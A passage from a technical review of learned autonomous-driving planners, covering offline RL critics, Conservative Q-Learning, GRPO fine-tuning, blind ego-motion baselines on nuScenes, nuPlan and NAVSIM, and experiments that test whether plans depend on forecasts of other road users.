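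A common method trains two networks, an actor, which is the planner itself, and a critic. The critic, written $Q(s,a)$, estimates the total future reward of taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and letting the actor choose from then on. A discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight. Each training step takes a recorded situation $s$, the human's action $a$, the reward $r$ and the next situation $s'$, and moves $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

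$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'), \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s').$$

The next action $a'$ comes from the actor, not from the recording. The target therefore combines one observed reward with the critic's estimate of the later rewards. The actor learns to give more probability to actions with a high $Q$.

A critic can teach a planner to anticipate without an explicit forecast. In Guillen-Perez's planner, the reward includes a penalty that rises steeply as the time to collision with the vehicle ahead falls below a threshold. To estimate that penalty several seconds in advance, the critic has to anticipate a cut-in from the current positions and speeds of the 15 nearest road users, the ego vehicle's motion, the map and the route. The actor can learn from this critic to slow down early, although the system has no scene forecast for its plan to depend on.

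The method is weakest when it estimates $Q(s', a')$ for an action $a'$ that nobody took in the data. Suppose the recordings of the cut-in contain easing off, with a true value of 8, and holding speed, with a true value of 5. Pulling onto the hard shoulder never occurs and has a true value of 1, but the critic has no data on it and happens to estimate 9. The actor then learns to choose the hard shoulder. The error also spreads to the previous step. With a reward of 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, that step's target becomes 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1 instead of 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2.

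A planner that learned by driving would try driving on the shoulder, receive a low reward and correct its estimate, but one trained on a fixed dataset gets no such correction. Levine and colleagues show the effect for a simulated running robot trained with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that also rewards the actor for keeping its choices varied. The robot's performance improved at first, then collapsed as training continued, and a larger dataset did not generally prevent the collapse.

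One remedy makes the critic deliberately pessimistic. *Conservative Q-Learning*, the method that Guillen-Perez uses, adds a penalty to the critic's loss, which *Exclusively Penalized Q-learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes as

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big] + \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{data}}[Q(s,a)]\Big).$$

The term in large brackets lowers the value of actions that the actor prefers and raises the value of actions in the recordings. If the actor prefers an action that is also common in the recordings, the two effects roughly cancel. For driving on the hard shoulder, only the lowering applies and no recorded reward supports the value, so it falls until the actor stops choosing that action. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that the method's learned value for a policy is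 a lower bound on the true value.

Guillen-Perez's version replaces the average over the actor's choices with a soft maximum over all actions, which concentrates on the highest value. With estimates of 9, 8 and 5, about 72 per cent of the downward pressure falls on the hard shoulder, which has the highest estimate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives 1 to 10 as a common range for the weight $\alpha$. Too large a weight makes the critic too pessimistic to be useful. A related algorithm in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (2022) subtracts a penalty based on how often each action occurs in the data.

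Another remedy constrains the actor with a behaviour-cloning tether. The actor then maximises the critic's estimate plus a weighted term that rewards giving high probability to the recorded human action. DAP's fine-tuning is of this type. Levine and colleagues also give the policy that results from limiting how far it can move from the recorded drivers' behaviour $\pi_\beta$:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_\beta(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\big(Q(s,a)/\alpha\big).$$

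Here $\alpha$ sets how strongly the policy is held to the recorded behaviour. Suppose drivers eased off in 10 per cent of recorded cases and held speed in the rest. With $\alpha = 1$, an advantage of 1 for easing off raises its probability to only 23 per cent, and an advantage of 3 raises it to 69 per cent. A strong constraint can therefore preserve bad habits. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a task in which the recorded agent usually moved away from the goal. A policy held to the recorded action frequencies failed to learn the best route, but one limited only to actions that occurred in the data succeeded.

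The behavior that the planner is penalized for departing from affects how strongly its plan can depend on the forecast. Human drivers respond to traffic, so a penalty for departing from their recorded actions leaves room for this dependence. Some designers instead penalize departures from the planner's own earlier, behavior-cloned version. If that version ignored the forecast, the planner is penalized for any new response to it.

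Neither remedy supplies the missing experience. Li, Jin and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* that a policy meant to outperform the recorded one will unavoidably depart from the data. Most recorded driving is also competent, so the critic has few bad actions to compare with good ones. In *RAPiD*, Reddy, Barua and colleagues (2026) add variety by training their critic on a balanced mixture of human paths and paths from an existing planner, each scored by a rule similar to PDMS. The critic then guides training with a small weight, while another loss term keeps the paths close to human driving.

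These methods still train on recorded situations. The tether and the penalty limit which actions the planner takes in those situations, and a planner that acts like the recorded drivers will probably stay near the situations those drivers encountered. That reduces covariate shift indirectly, but the planner gets no practice recovering from its own mistakes.

### Scoring sampled paths against the recording

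GRPO, or Group Relative Policy Optimization, can do without a critic. The planner samples several paths for one recorded situation, and a scoring rule checks each against the map and the recorded movements of other road users. Training then raises the probability of paths that score above the group's average. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoIRL-AD*, use a form of this method on nuScenes. For $G$ sampled paths $\tau_g$ with total rewards $R_g$, the basic version of their loss is

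$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} A_g \log \pi(\tau_g \mid o), \qquad A_g = \frac{R_g - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)} .$$

The rule can score a path that nobody drove, so training does not rely on a network's estimates for unseen actions. But it does rely on the assumption that other road users would have moved exactly as they did in the recording. GRPO on recordings also leaves covariate shift largely uncorrected, because every group of sampled paths starts from a recorded situation.

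Dividing by the standard deviation strongly affects what the planner learns. In the earlier example, a neighbouring car cuts in during one scene in five. Holding speed scores 100 if the car stays in its lane and 0 if it cuts in, while easing off scores 91.7 if it stays and 100 if it cuts in. Suppose each group contains two paths of each kind. In a cut-in scene, the advantages are +1 for easing off and −1 for holding speed. In a scene where the car stays in its lane, the advantages are reversed but just as large, although the scores differ by only 8.3 points.

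A planner that cannot tell the two scenes apart therefore receives four updates towards holding speed for every equally large update towards easing off. It learns to hold speed, which scores 80 on average, although easing off would score 93.3. Without the division, the advantages would be ±50 in the cut-in scene and ±4.2 in the others, and the planner would learn to ease off. In this simple case, the normalised update doesn't reward general caution, and a planner can do well only by distinguishing the scenes. Real groups contain many other differences between paths, which would make the effect less clear-cut.

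Zheng and colleagues' reward also limits how far the planner can move from imitation. At each step it multiplies a collision score, which is 0 after a crash and 1 otherwise, by a term that falls as the action departs from the human's. A collision-free human path therefore gets the highest possible score. The reward penalises near-copies of the human path that crash, which addresses the parked-car problem described earlier, but it cannot score a better path above the human's.

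### When a reward should make the forecast worth using

A reward for avoiding collisions depends on where other road users go, so any information about their movements can help the planner earn it. The reward is calculated from the recorded movements, not from the model's forecast. In many cut-ins, the planner can already recognise the manoeuvre from the other car's recent positions. Training with rewards should therefore increase the planner's use of the forecast only if the forecast adds information that the planner cannot easily get from those positions.

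The planner must also sample paths that differ in ways that affect the score. If a cloned planner holds speed in every sample, all its paths score 0 when the car cuts in. No path beats the average, so the planner learns nothing from the scene where the forecast would have helped most. Sampling more varied paths helps, but a strong tether to the cloned planner limits that variety.

The forecast has to be accurate enough as well. Suppose it catches a share $h$ of cut-ins and raises a false alarm in a share $f$ of the other scenes. A planner that eases off whenever the forecast shows a cut-in then averages

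$$80 + 20h - 6.7f$$

on PDMS. If $f$ is 10 per cent, the forecast must catch 70 per cent of cut-ins before following it beats the 93.3 earned by always easing off. Below that level, a planner trained to maximise the average score should learn to disregard the forecast.

The normalised GRPO update gives a different result because it treats large and small differences in reward alike. It trains the planner to ease off at an alarm whenever alarms are right more than half the time. A forecast that catches 60 per cent of cut-ins and raises false alarms in 10 per cent of other scenes is right in 60 per cent of its alarms. The planner would learn to follow this forecast and average 91.3, two points less than a planner that always eases off. Reward training can thus strengthen coupling beyond the point where it benefits the driving.

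### What a recording leaves out

Other road users respond to the ego vehicle, but a recording contains their response to only one path. Suppose a recorded driver brakes to let the human driving the ego vehicle merge. In replay, that driver brakes whichever path the planner samples, even one that gives no sign of merging, so the planner may learn to count on braking that was a response to the human's own move. Conversely, if a sampled path merges in front of a car whose driver would have made room, the replayed car keeps its recorded speed and the path may score as a collision.

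Every path in a group is scored against the same recorded traffic, so comparing the scores cannot teach the model how its forecast of other road users should change with the path. Planners such as DTPP need evidence of this because they forecast others' reactions to each candidate path. Rewards on recordings can still teach a model to make its plan follow its forecast.

A learned world model might fill the gap. Zheng and colleagues train one that predicts the scene's future features from its present features and the ego path. In their full method, a critic evaluates the futures it predicts for sampled paths. But the model learned only from human paths, and they warn that its errors on other paths can lead to overestimated values. To guard against this, they train one actor by imitation and another on rewards, and periodically blend the worse-scoring actor's weights with the other's or replace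 them.

Like the training-only forecasts described earlier, this world model creates no coupling, because the actor chooses its path before the model predicts what follows.

Yadav and colleagues tried to make the surrounding traffic react by simulating it with their own prediction model. The simulated road users largely reproduced their recorded paths, and the team went back to replaying the recordings.

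## How well planners score with little view of the scene

If recent ego motion makes a forecast redundant in most frames, a planner should match human paths while seeing almost nothing of the traffic. Several research groups have tested this by comparing planners given deliberately poor inputs with full planners on the standard benchmarks. If a planner that cannot see other road users scores as well as one that can, a good score is no evidence that a planner uses its view of the traffic, let alone a forecast.

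### Ego motion alone on nuScenes

In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on 21 numbers describing the ego vehicle's position and heading in four recent frames, its current velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, go straight or turn right. The network received no camera images, map or information about other road users. Over three seconds, its planned paths were on average 0.29 metres from the human driver's. VAD-Base, a leading planner of the time that used cameras as well as ego motion, averaged 0.37 metres. VAD-Base had the lower collision rate, 0.14 against 0.19 per cent, but the difference amounts to two or three of the 4,819 test samples.

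Zhai and colleagues added the inputs one at a time. With past positions alone, the error was 0.97 metres. Adding acceleration reduced it to 0.49, then velocity to 0.35, then the command to 0.29. The command reveals a little about the path the human drove, because it comes from the recording. It is "left" or "right" whenever the human moves more than two metres sideways in the next three seconds.

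In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison using the same implementation of the metrics for every planner. They removed past positions from the small network's inputs because a human driver had produced them. They also counted how often a planned path crosses the edge of the road, which the usual metrics don't measure.

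| Planner | Average error (m) | Collisions (%) | Road-edge crossings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego motion only | 0.35 | 0.37 | 2.93 |
| VAD, cameras and ego motion | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 |
| UniAD, cameras and ego motion | 0.46 | 0.37 | 1.59 |
| VAD, cameras only | 1.25 | 1.09 | 3.82 |
| UniAD, cameras only | 1.03 | 0.77 | 1.93 |
| Hold speed and go straight | 0.83 | 1.08 | 8.62 |

The camera planners matched the blind network's error and collision rate only when they also received ego motion. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to how much of nuScenes is straight driving.

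A planner can score worse on the distance metric even when it gains useful information. When Li and colleagues trained a simple camera planner to read the lane map as well, its average error rose from 0.55 to 0.96 metres, but its road-edge crossings fell from 4.26 to 2.60 per cent. In turns, its collisions fell from 2.25 to 0.78 per cent. Turns made up only about 13 per cent of the test data, so this benefit was hard to see in the averages.

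Newer planners have since overtaken VAD and UniAD, but researchers still report the nuScenes error. Ye and colleagues give an error of 0.27 metres for DAP, two centimetres lower than that of the blind network from 2023.

### What a match with a blind planner means

The comparison shows that a planner can get a low error on nuScenes without the scene, but not that VAD or UniAD ignores the scene. Routine frames dominate the average error, so a planner that responds to traffic may score hardly better than one that doesn't. UniAD's paths crossed the road edge about half as often as the blind network's, which suggests that UniAD made some use of its cameras.

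When Li and colleagues fed VAD blank images, its detection of objects and lanes failed completely, yet its average planning error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. Halving the speed reading instead raised the error to 3.19 metres. VAD's plans on this data therefore depended mostly on speed, although a false speed would mislead any planner. The cameras still had some influence, since blanking them raised the collision rate from 0.33 to 0.54 per cent and road-edge crossings by half. Removing single vehicles or rewriting the forecast is a more precise test than blanking every camera.

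### Copying the human and driving well on nuPlan

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, found a similar result on nuPlan and then tested the planners by having them drive in simulation. Their small network, PDM-Open, receives the centreline of its route for the next 120 metres and its own motion over the last two seconds, but no information about other vehicles. The paper's test set, Val14, contains 1,118 scenarios of 14 types. nuPlan's open-loop score rewards closeness to the human's path over eight seconds, and its closed-loop score rewards safe, comfortable progress in simulation.

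| Planner | Open-loop | Closed-loop, replayed traffic | Closed-loop, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open (centreline and ego motion) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| GC-PGP (learned, lane graph) | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| Urban Driver (learned, detailed map) | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN (learned, top-down image) | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| IDM (rules) | 38 | 76 | 77 |

PDM-Open had the best open-loop score in this comparison but did badly in closed loop. *PlannerRFT*, a later paper on reward fine-tuning, lists it at 53.5 in replayed traffic, against 92.8 for PDM-Closed. The 53.5 is close to the score Dauner and colleagues report for a version of PDM-Open that doesn't use past motion. A hybrid of PDM-Closed and GC-PGP, rather than PDM-Open, won the 2023 nuPlan challenge.

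PDM-Closed is almost entirely hand-written. It builds 15 candidate paths along the centreline by combining five target speeds with three sideways positions, and predicts that every other road user will keep its present speed and direction. It then simulates each candidate for four seconds and picks the one with the best score.

Open-loop and closed-loop scores disagree partly because they measure different things. In one scenario in the paper, IDM, the car-following rule that also controls nuPlan's reactive traffic, chose a different lane from the human's but stayed safely on the road, so its open-loop score was low and its closed-loop score was high. PDM-Open chose the human's lane, but its small errors accumulated and it left the road.

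The open-loop and closed-loop scores also depend on different parts of the path. nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds of each plan, whereas the open-loop score covers eight. Dauner and colleagues exploited this by adding learned corrections to PDM-Closed's path after the two-second mark. The open-loop score doubled from 42 to 84, and the closed-loop scores did not change. When they applied the corrections from the start of the path, the open-loop score reached 87, but the reactive closed-loop score fell from 92 to 58.

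Part of the gap between PDM-Open and PDM-Closed comes from PDM-Open drifting off the road. This drift is covariate shift, which seeing other vehicles would not fix. In another test in the paper, removing PDM-Closed's constant-speed forecast lowered its score in reactive traffic from 92 to 86. That is a drop of 6 points, compared with a gap of 38 between the two planners in the same traffic.

Imitation can also produce good closed-loop driving. *PlannerRFT* reports that Diffusion Planner, which learned by imitation and sees the traffic, scored 89.9 on Val14 in replayed traffic. On a harder nuPlan test set, Diffusion Planner scored 76.0 in replayed traffic, ahead of PDM-Closed at 65.1, but in reactive traffic PDM-Closed led by 75.2 to 69.2. PDM-Open, which cannot see other vehicles, scored far lower than both on that set, with 33.5 in replayed traffic and 35.8 in reactive traffic.

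### Which open-loop scores predict driving

Distance error remains a poor guide to closed-loop score across larger groups of planners. Cao and colleagues found almost no correlation between it and nuPlan's closed-loop score for their 83 planners. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published scores with results on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator with reactive traffic. It reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between distance error and driving score for seven planners, where −1 would mean that lower error always went with a higher score. However, the seven pairs of numbers in its table give −0.14.

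NAVSIM's PDMS predicted closed-loop driving much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight planners. Of its components, progress had the highest correlation (0.83), while collision avoidance reached only 0.45. SafeDrive had the best collision score but ranked third on PDMS and fifth on Bench2Drive, which Wang and colleagues attribute to penalties for driving too slowly.

Eight planners is a small sample, and a different sample gave a less favourable result. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) tested 82 variants of one imitation-trained planner, TransFuser, on longer CARLA routes. The best existing offline measure had a correlation of about 0.61 with the driving score, and the PDM score predicted driving less well than it had on nuPlan. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, recommends using open-loop scores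 only as auxiliary indicators.

### Ego motion alone on NAVSIM v2

Newer benchmarks have made it harder for planners to score well without a view of the scene. On the second version of NAVSIM, *ResAD* (2025) lists a blind ego-motion network at 64.0 on the extended score, EPDMS, and TransFuser, which uses cameras and laser scans, at 76.7. More recent planners in Ye and colleagues' comparison score between 81.4 and 89.5.

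The ego-motion network left the drivable area in 22 per cent of scenes, against 10 per cent for TransFuser, and scored 92.7 for driving in the correct direction, against 97.8. The gap in avoiding collisions was smaller, at 93.1 against 96.9, and progress was almost equal. The ego-motion network seems to have lacked mainly a view of the road, which doesn't move and needs no forecast. A planner can therefore beat this baseline by a wide margin and still make little use of predicted traffic.

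The scores of 64.0 and 76.7 may not be comparable with those of recent planners, because they probably predate a fix to the scoring code. EPDMS should cancel a penalty when the human driver broke the same rule in the same scene, but *Driving on Registers* (2026) describes a bug that stopped the early code from doing so. *EponaX* (2026) lists TransFuser at 84.0 under the corrected rule, but that is also TransFuser's score on the first version of NAVSIM, so it could be a copying error.

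The two-stage test on harder scenes leaves much more room for improvement. DiffusionDrive scores 84.5 on the ordinary test, but *EponaX* lists it at 27.5 on this one. Cao and colleagues multiply the two stage scores, so 27.5 corresponds to about 52 in each stage if the two are equal. The second stage starts the planner up to two metres to either side of where the human driver ended up. The planner then has to steer back, so continuing its recent motion probably works less well.

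### Correct answers and correct paths

Some newer planners include a language model and output written reasons for their plans, which can be used as another check on how they interpret a scene. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao et al., 2026) tested ten such planners and three general models that take images and text. It sorted the visible objects in nuScenes scenes by their effect on the ego vehicle. An object is active if its absence over the previous two seconds would have changed the ego vehicle's motion, as with a green light. A dormant object, such as a pedestrian beside a crossing, could start to affect that motion within half a second. All other objects are distractors. A language model proposed the labels, and human reviewers corrected them in 46 per cent of the scenes.

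The team built 7,285 questions from these labels, for example whether the ego vehicle would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. The best model answered 70.6 per cent correctly, compared with 45.8 per cent expected from guessing, and four of the 13 models did worse than guessing.

Across the 13 models, the share of questions answered correctly was almost uncorrelated with path error (−0.1). UniDrive-VLA had the lowest path error, 0.68 metres, but answered only 54.9 per cent of the questions correctly. With so few models, the true correlation could lie between about −0.6 and 0.5, so the result doesn't rule out a moderate link.

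Chembu and colleagues also asked the models to plan paths under changed conditions and compared the results with 1,000 synthetic reference paths. When the question changed something in the present scene, the average error was 4.46 metres, compared with 3.70 metres for the scenes as recorded. UniDrive-VLA's error rose from 0.68 to 2.90 metres. Some models barely changed their paths, some swerved wildly and others stopped by default. This tests coupling only imperfectly, because the text described the change while the images still showed the original scene. A model that keeps driving when the text describes a red light and the cameras show a green one might still stop for a real red light.

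The study also compared driving models with the general models they were built from. Training for driving lowered scores on the questions by 2 to 34 percentage points. OpenREAD and UniDrive-VLA, two driving models built on the same general model, ended 9 points apart. Chembu and colleagues attribute the difference to rewards, arguing that rewards based on the answers themselves lowered scores less than rewards that tied the reasoning to recorded paths. Comparing two systems can't establish this, since they may differ in more than their rewards.

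In a single scene, the team also replaced a model's written reasoning with reasoning that called for different behaviour. Alpamayo-1.5's planned path did not change, and neither did OpenREAD's as long as it could see the images. One scene is too few to generalise from, but this method tests the influence of the reasoning directly, which a comparison of scores cannot do.

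## What happens to the plan when the forecast is changed

The sensitivity test described earlier measures coupling directly because it changes only the forecast inside a trained planner. Comparing one planner trained with a forecast to another trained without it measures the effect of training on the forecast instead. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) makes this point about driving models that write out their reasoning before they plan. An earlier team had trained such models with and without the written reasoning and found that planning could stay strong without it. That comparison shows how much training on reasoning adds to the score, but not whether a given model's path would change if its reasoning did, because the team did not alter the reasoning while keeping the model and the scene the same.

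### Moving one predicted vehicle

Jeon, Kim and colleagues altered predictions inside trained models in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*. They compared three models that had learned from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of nine-second traffic scenes stored as object positions and road maps:

- The behaviour-cloning model copied human drivers in up to 80,000 scenes.
- The reinforcement-learning model learned by driving in a simulator, where copies of it controlled the cars in up to 10,000 scenes for a billion steps. It never imitated a human driver.
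- SMART learned by imitation to predict the paths of all the vehicles in a scene. It has no ego vehicle, so the team assigned that role to one vehicle and treated its nearest neighbour as the other car.

The behaviour-cloning and reinforcement-learning models output only the ego vehicle's next action, so they have no explicit forecast to edit. Jeon and colleagues looked for one in the models' internal features using linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's features while the network stays fixed. The probes predicted which cell of an 8 × 8 grid, 100 metres on each side, a vehicle would occupy one, two, three or four seconds later. Probes on the early layers predicted the future positions of surrounding vehicles, and probes on the later layers predicted those of the ego vehicle, which the team treated as its plan.

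For each cell $l$ and future time $s$, a probe learns a weight vector $w_l^s$. Shifting a vehicle's features in that direction makes the probe more likely to place the vehicle in that cell. To move a surrounding vehicle $o$ with features $g_o$, the team therefore computed

$$g'_o = g_o + \frac{\alpha}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} w_l^s ,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit and $|S|$ is the number of future times. The rest of the network then ran as usual, and the ego probes showed whether the plan had changed. In the cut-in example, this edit would push the neighbouring car's features towards the cell that the ego vehicle is about to enter, and a well-coupled planner would slow down or steer away.

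In most cases the team moved another vehicle, for example onto the ego path, so that the ego vehicle ought to respond. In the rest, it replaced a wrong prediction with the vehicle's true future position and checked whether the plan improved. It labelled 100 scenes for each model and discarded unsuitable ones, such as those with only one vehicle. The table gives the number of cases in which the decoded plan changed as it should.

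| Model | All cases | Vehicle moved | Wrong prediction corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 36 of 59 | 28 of 43 | 8 of 16 |
| Reinforcement learning | 37 of 58 | 32 of 53 | 5 of 5 |
| SMART (imitation) | 40 of 64 | 33 of 51 | 7 of 13 |

All three models responded in a little over 60 per cent of cases. The plans of the models trained only by imitation therefore depend on where their features place other vehicles, about as often as the reinforcement-learning model's plans do. The samples are small, however, so the true rate for the reinforcement-learning model could be anywhere from 15 percentage points below the behaviour-cloning model's rate to 20 points above it.

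The models differed more in how they responded. When the right response was to change route, the behaviour-cloning model did so in 20 of 23 cases and the reinforcement-learning model in 12 of 21. When the ego vehicle should have sped up, the behaviour-cloning model did so in 4 of 15 cases and the reinforcement-learning model in 11 of 16. Some of these failures may come from the coarse grid, because a plan that is 2 metres per second faster gains only 8 metres in four seconds and each cell is 12.5 metres wide.

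The comparison gives no evidence about reward fine-tuning, because the reinforcement-learning model did not start from an imitation-trained one. The inputs also differed, with five moments of history for the behaviour-cloning model and only one for the reinforcement-learning model. The team did not count how often a random edit changes the plan. In some of the few examples shown, the random edit left the plan unchanged, while in another the plan began to zigzag. A vehicle's features also encode its current position, so editing them may change more than the forecast.

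The forecasts in these features were weak to begin with. In the behaviour-cloning model, the probes' F1 scores, which penalise both missed and false detections, were below 10 per cent for surrounding vehicles and above 50 per cent for the ego vehicle. Reinforcement learning on more scenes did not improve the long-range forecast. After training on 100 scenes, probes on the reinforcement-learning model's features outscored probes on its raw inputs by 5.7 points for positions four seconds ahead, but this advantage disappeared with 10,000 scenes. For positions one second ahead, the advantage grew slightly, from 4.9 to 5.6 points.

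In crashes, the forecast came too late. Jeon and colleagues compared probe readings from the last four seconds before a collision with the average readings over whole drives. In the behaviour-cloning model, the signal for a nearby vehicle stayed weak and spread out until the last second. The reinforcement-learning model followed a similar pattern, though it crashed so rarely that many grid cells had too few cases to analyse. If the ego vehicle approaches a stationary car at 15 metres per second, it is 15 metres away one second before impact, and stopping in time takes a deceleration of 7.5 metres per second squared, close to the limit of a car's brakes on a dry road. But the sample favours late forecasts, because the analysis leaves out drives in which a model recognised the danger early and avoided a crash.

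The team also removed other vehicles at random from 10,000 unseen scenes and let the models drive. With every other vehicle gone, the models left the road more often and made less progress, even though driving should be easiest on an empty road. Training on more scenes reduced this effect. The likely cause is that the dataset contains few scenes with a single vehicle, so the models had little practice on empty roads. Some of their sensitivity to other vehicles therefore has no benefit.

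### Removing one road user at a time

*CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a planner responds to the right vehicles. It used SparseDrive, an imitation-trained camera planner that represents each detected road user as a vector. Across 81 nuScenes frames, it set each of 4,016 vectors to zero in turn, reran only the planning part of the network, and measured how much the planned path changed.

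A separate rule used position, speed, object type and detection confidence to score how plausibly each road user could affect the ego vehicle. A car in the ego vehicle's lane or on course to hit it scores high, and a parked car well off the road scores near zero. Removing a road user that the rule rated relevant changed the path by 4.6 per cent on average, compared with 0.5 per cent for an irrelevant one. By this measure SparseDrive, which learned to plan by imitation, responds mostly to relevant road users.

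Guo and colleagues found that the most influential irrelevant road user in each frame changed the path by 4.8 per cent on average, as much as a typical relevant one. They interpret this as occasional but severe reliance on road users that cannot matter. However, this compares a maximum with an average. Each frame contained about 50 road users, most of them irrelevant, and the largest of several dozen small effects is usually well above their mean.

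The rule can also make a planner that anticipates a cut-in appear to rely on an irrelevant vehicle. If a car in the next lane is about to cut in but is still driving straight, the rule would give it a low score because it is outside the ego vehicle's lane and not on a collision course, even if the planner slowed down for it. Guo and colleagues report this kind of error in their simulated scenes, where the rule sometimes wrongly flagged a slow, distant car that was cutting in. The audit also removes everything the planner knows about a road user, including its present position, so it does not isolate the effect of the forecast.

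Blanking the vehicles that the audit flagged as wrongly influential raised SparseDrive's average distance from the human path only from 0.89 to 0.96 metres. Guo and colleagues conclude that distance error barely reflects which vehicles a plan depends on, but the error would also change little if the flagged vehicles had little influence. They did not test whether the modified planner drives better in simulation.

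They warn that one stability test can give a misleading score for such a repair. The test deletes all the irrelevant vehicles and checks that the plan stays the same. If the repair has already deleted them, the test changes nothing, and the repair gets a perfect score whether or not it helped. In their simulated scenes, they avoided this by inserting a new irrelevant object that the repair had never processed. On the nuScenes frames, they had only the flawed test, on which the score rose from 0.887 to 0.896.

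### Giving the planner a wrong forecast

The planner in *ForeDrive* makes it easier to separate the forecast's effect on the plan from that of the present scene. It receives features of the current camera image and, through a separate connection, predicted features for one, two, three and four seconds ahead. The team trained it by imitation alone, then replaced only the predicted features without changing the planner. In the version they used, the forecast could affect the plan only through these features. The table gives the results for NAVSIM's 12,147 test scenes.

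| Forecast given to the planner | PDMS | Progress | Time to collision | Staying on the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | 89.4 | 83.6 | 95.4 | 97.1 |
| Its own, in shuffled time order | 89.4 | 83.6 | 95.4 | 97.1 |
| Features of the actual future | 89.6 | 83.5 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| Its own, with 75 per cent blanked | 89.0 | 82.7 | 95.7 | 96.7 |
| All zeros | 88.0 | 81.2 | 95.9 | 95.8 |
| Present features, repeated | 87.0 | 81.7 | 93.7 | 95.6 |
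| The forecast from another scene | 87.0 | 81.7 | 93.2 | 95.9 |

Giving the planner a wrong forecast harmed the plan more than giving it none. Replacing the forecast with another scene's lowered the PDMS by 2.4 points, while replacing it with zeros lowered it by 1.4. With another scene's forecast, the plan also failed the time-to-collision test in about 270 more scenes, while with zeros it failed in slightly fewer. If the planner had used the forecast only as a generic signal, another scene's forecast would have worked as well as the original. The plan therefore depends on the forecast's content, even though the planner was never trained on rewards.

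It is less clear how much of this concerns other road users. A forecast from another scene shows a different road as well as different traffic, and the planner also left the road more often. Repeating the present features keeps the right road and removes the other cars' motion, but it also removes the changes in view caused by the ego vehicle's own movement. A direct test would change only the predicted motion of one car, as Jeon and colleagues tried to do.

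Shuffling the time order of the forecast had no effect on any part of the score. The planner apparently does not use the forecast's timing, although whether a car cuts in one second or four seconds from now determines how hard the vehicle must brake. The team suggests that the planner pools the four predictions into a general impression of the future, and that the predictions may be too smooth to differ much. However, a separate experiment indicates that the predictions do differ and contain timing information that the planner leaves unused. A small network trained to reconstruct the human's path from the forecast alone had an average error of 1.55 metres with the forecast in the right order and 2.52 metres with the order shuffled.

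### Giving the planner a perfect forecast

Distelzweig and colleagues also gave planners the true future. They used planners that forecast explicit paths and replaced the predicted paths of the ten nearest road users with the true ones. In another test, they masked the predictions altogether. When the simulated traffic reacts to the ego vehicle, another car's true path is its reaction to the plan being considered.

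The team scored the planners from 0 to 100 in closed loop on nuPlan's mostly routine Val14 scenarios and on interPlan's 80 harder ones. The interPlan scenarios include jaywalkers, parked vehicles in the way and lane changes in dense traffic.

| Planner | Val14: own forecast | Perfect | None | interPlan: own forecast | Perfect | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 92.8 | 93.8 | 41.1 | 41.9 | – | 30.6 |
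| GameFormer with DIPP | 79.8 | 81.0 | 58.1 | 21.3 | 19.0 | 13.2 |
| DIPP | 73.4 | 74.2 | 49.6 | 21.3 | 12.9 | 13.1 |
| DTPP | 64.5 | 53.7 | 51.1 | 37.3 | 25.1 | 21.7 |
| GameFormer | 35.0 | 33.9 | 30.2 | 4.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

The Val14 figures are for replayed traffic and the interPlan figures are for reactive traffic. PDM-Closed has no perfect-forecast score on interPlan because it makes its forecast before choosing a path, so the forecast cannot account for how other road users will react to that path.

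On Val14, every planner did worst without a forecast, so the plans depend on the predicted paths. But perfect forecasts added at most 1.2 points there, and on interPlan they lowered the score of every learned planner. With perfect forecasts, DTPP had fewer collisions on interPlan but scored 12 points lower. Because interPlan has only 80 scenarios, about ten of them could account for a loss of that size.

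Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that planners of this kind fail to exploit predictions, but their results have other possible explanations, including the benchmark. PDM-Closed has no training that could have adapted it to flawed predictions, yet a perfect forecast improved its Val14 score by only one point. Its constant-speed forecast is already good enough in most Val14 scenarios, so a better one adds little.

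The learned planners may also have adapted to errors in their own predictions, as ForeDrive may have. DTPP learned its cost function alongside its own predictions, so the function may judge true paths poorly. Distelzweig and colleagues reject one version of this explanation, that simulated traffic differs from real traffic, because true paths did not help in replayed traffic either. Their result does not rule out a mismatch between true paths and the predictions the planner trained on.

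A forecast can improve a plan only if the planner also has a good alternative path to choose. In an interPlan scene that required several lane changes, none of the learned planners the team examined produced a lane-changing path. A forecast that the current lane will be blocked cannot help if every candidate stays in that lane. When the team gave PDM-Closed more varied candidates, including paths into neighbouring lanes, its interPlan score rose from 41.9 to 63.7. Adding the same number of candidates of the old kind raised it only to 43.0.

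### Taking the forecast away

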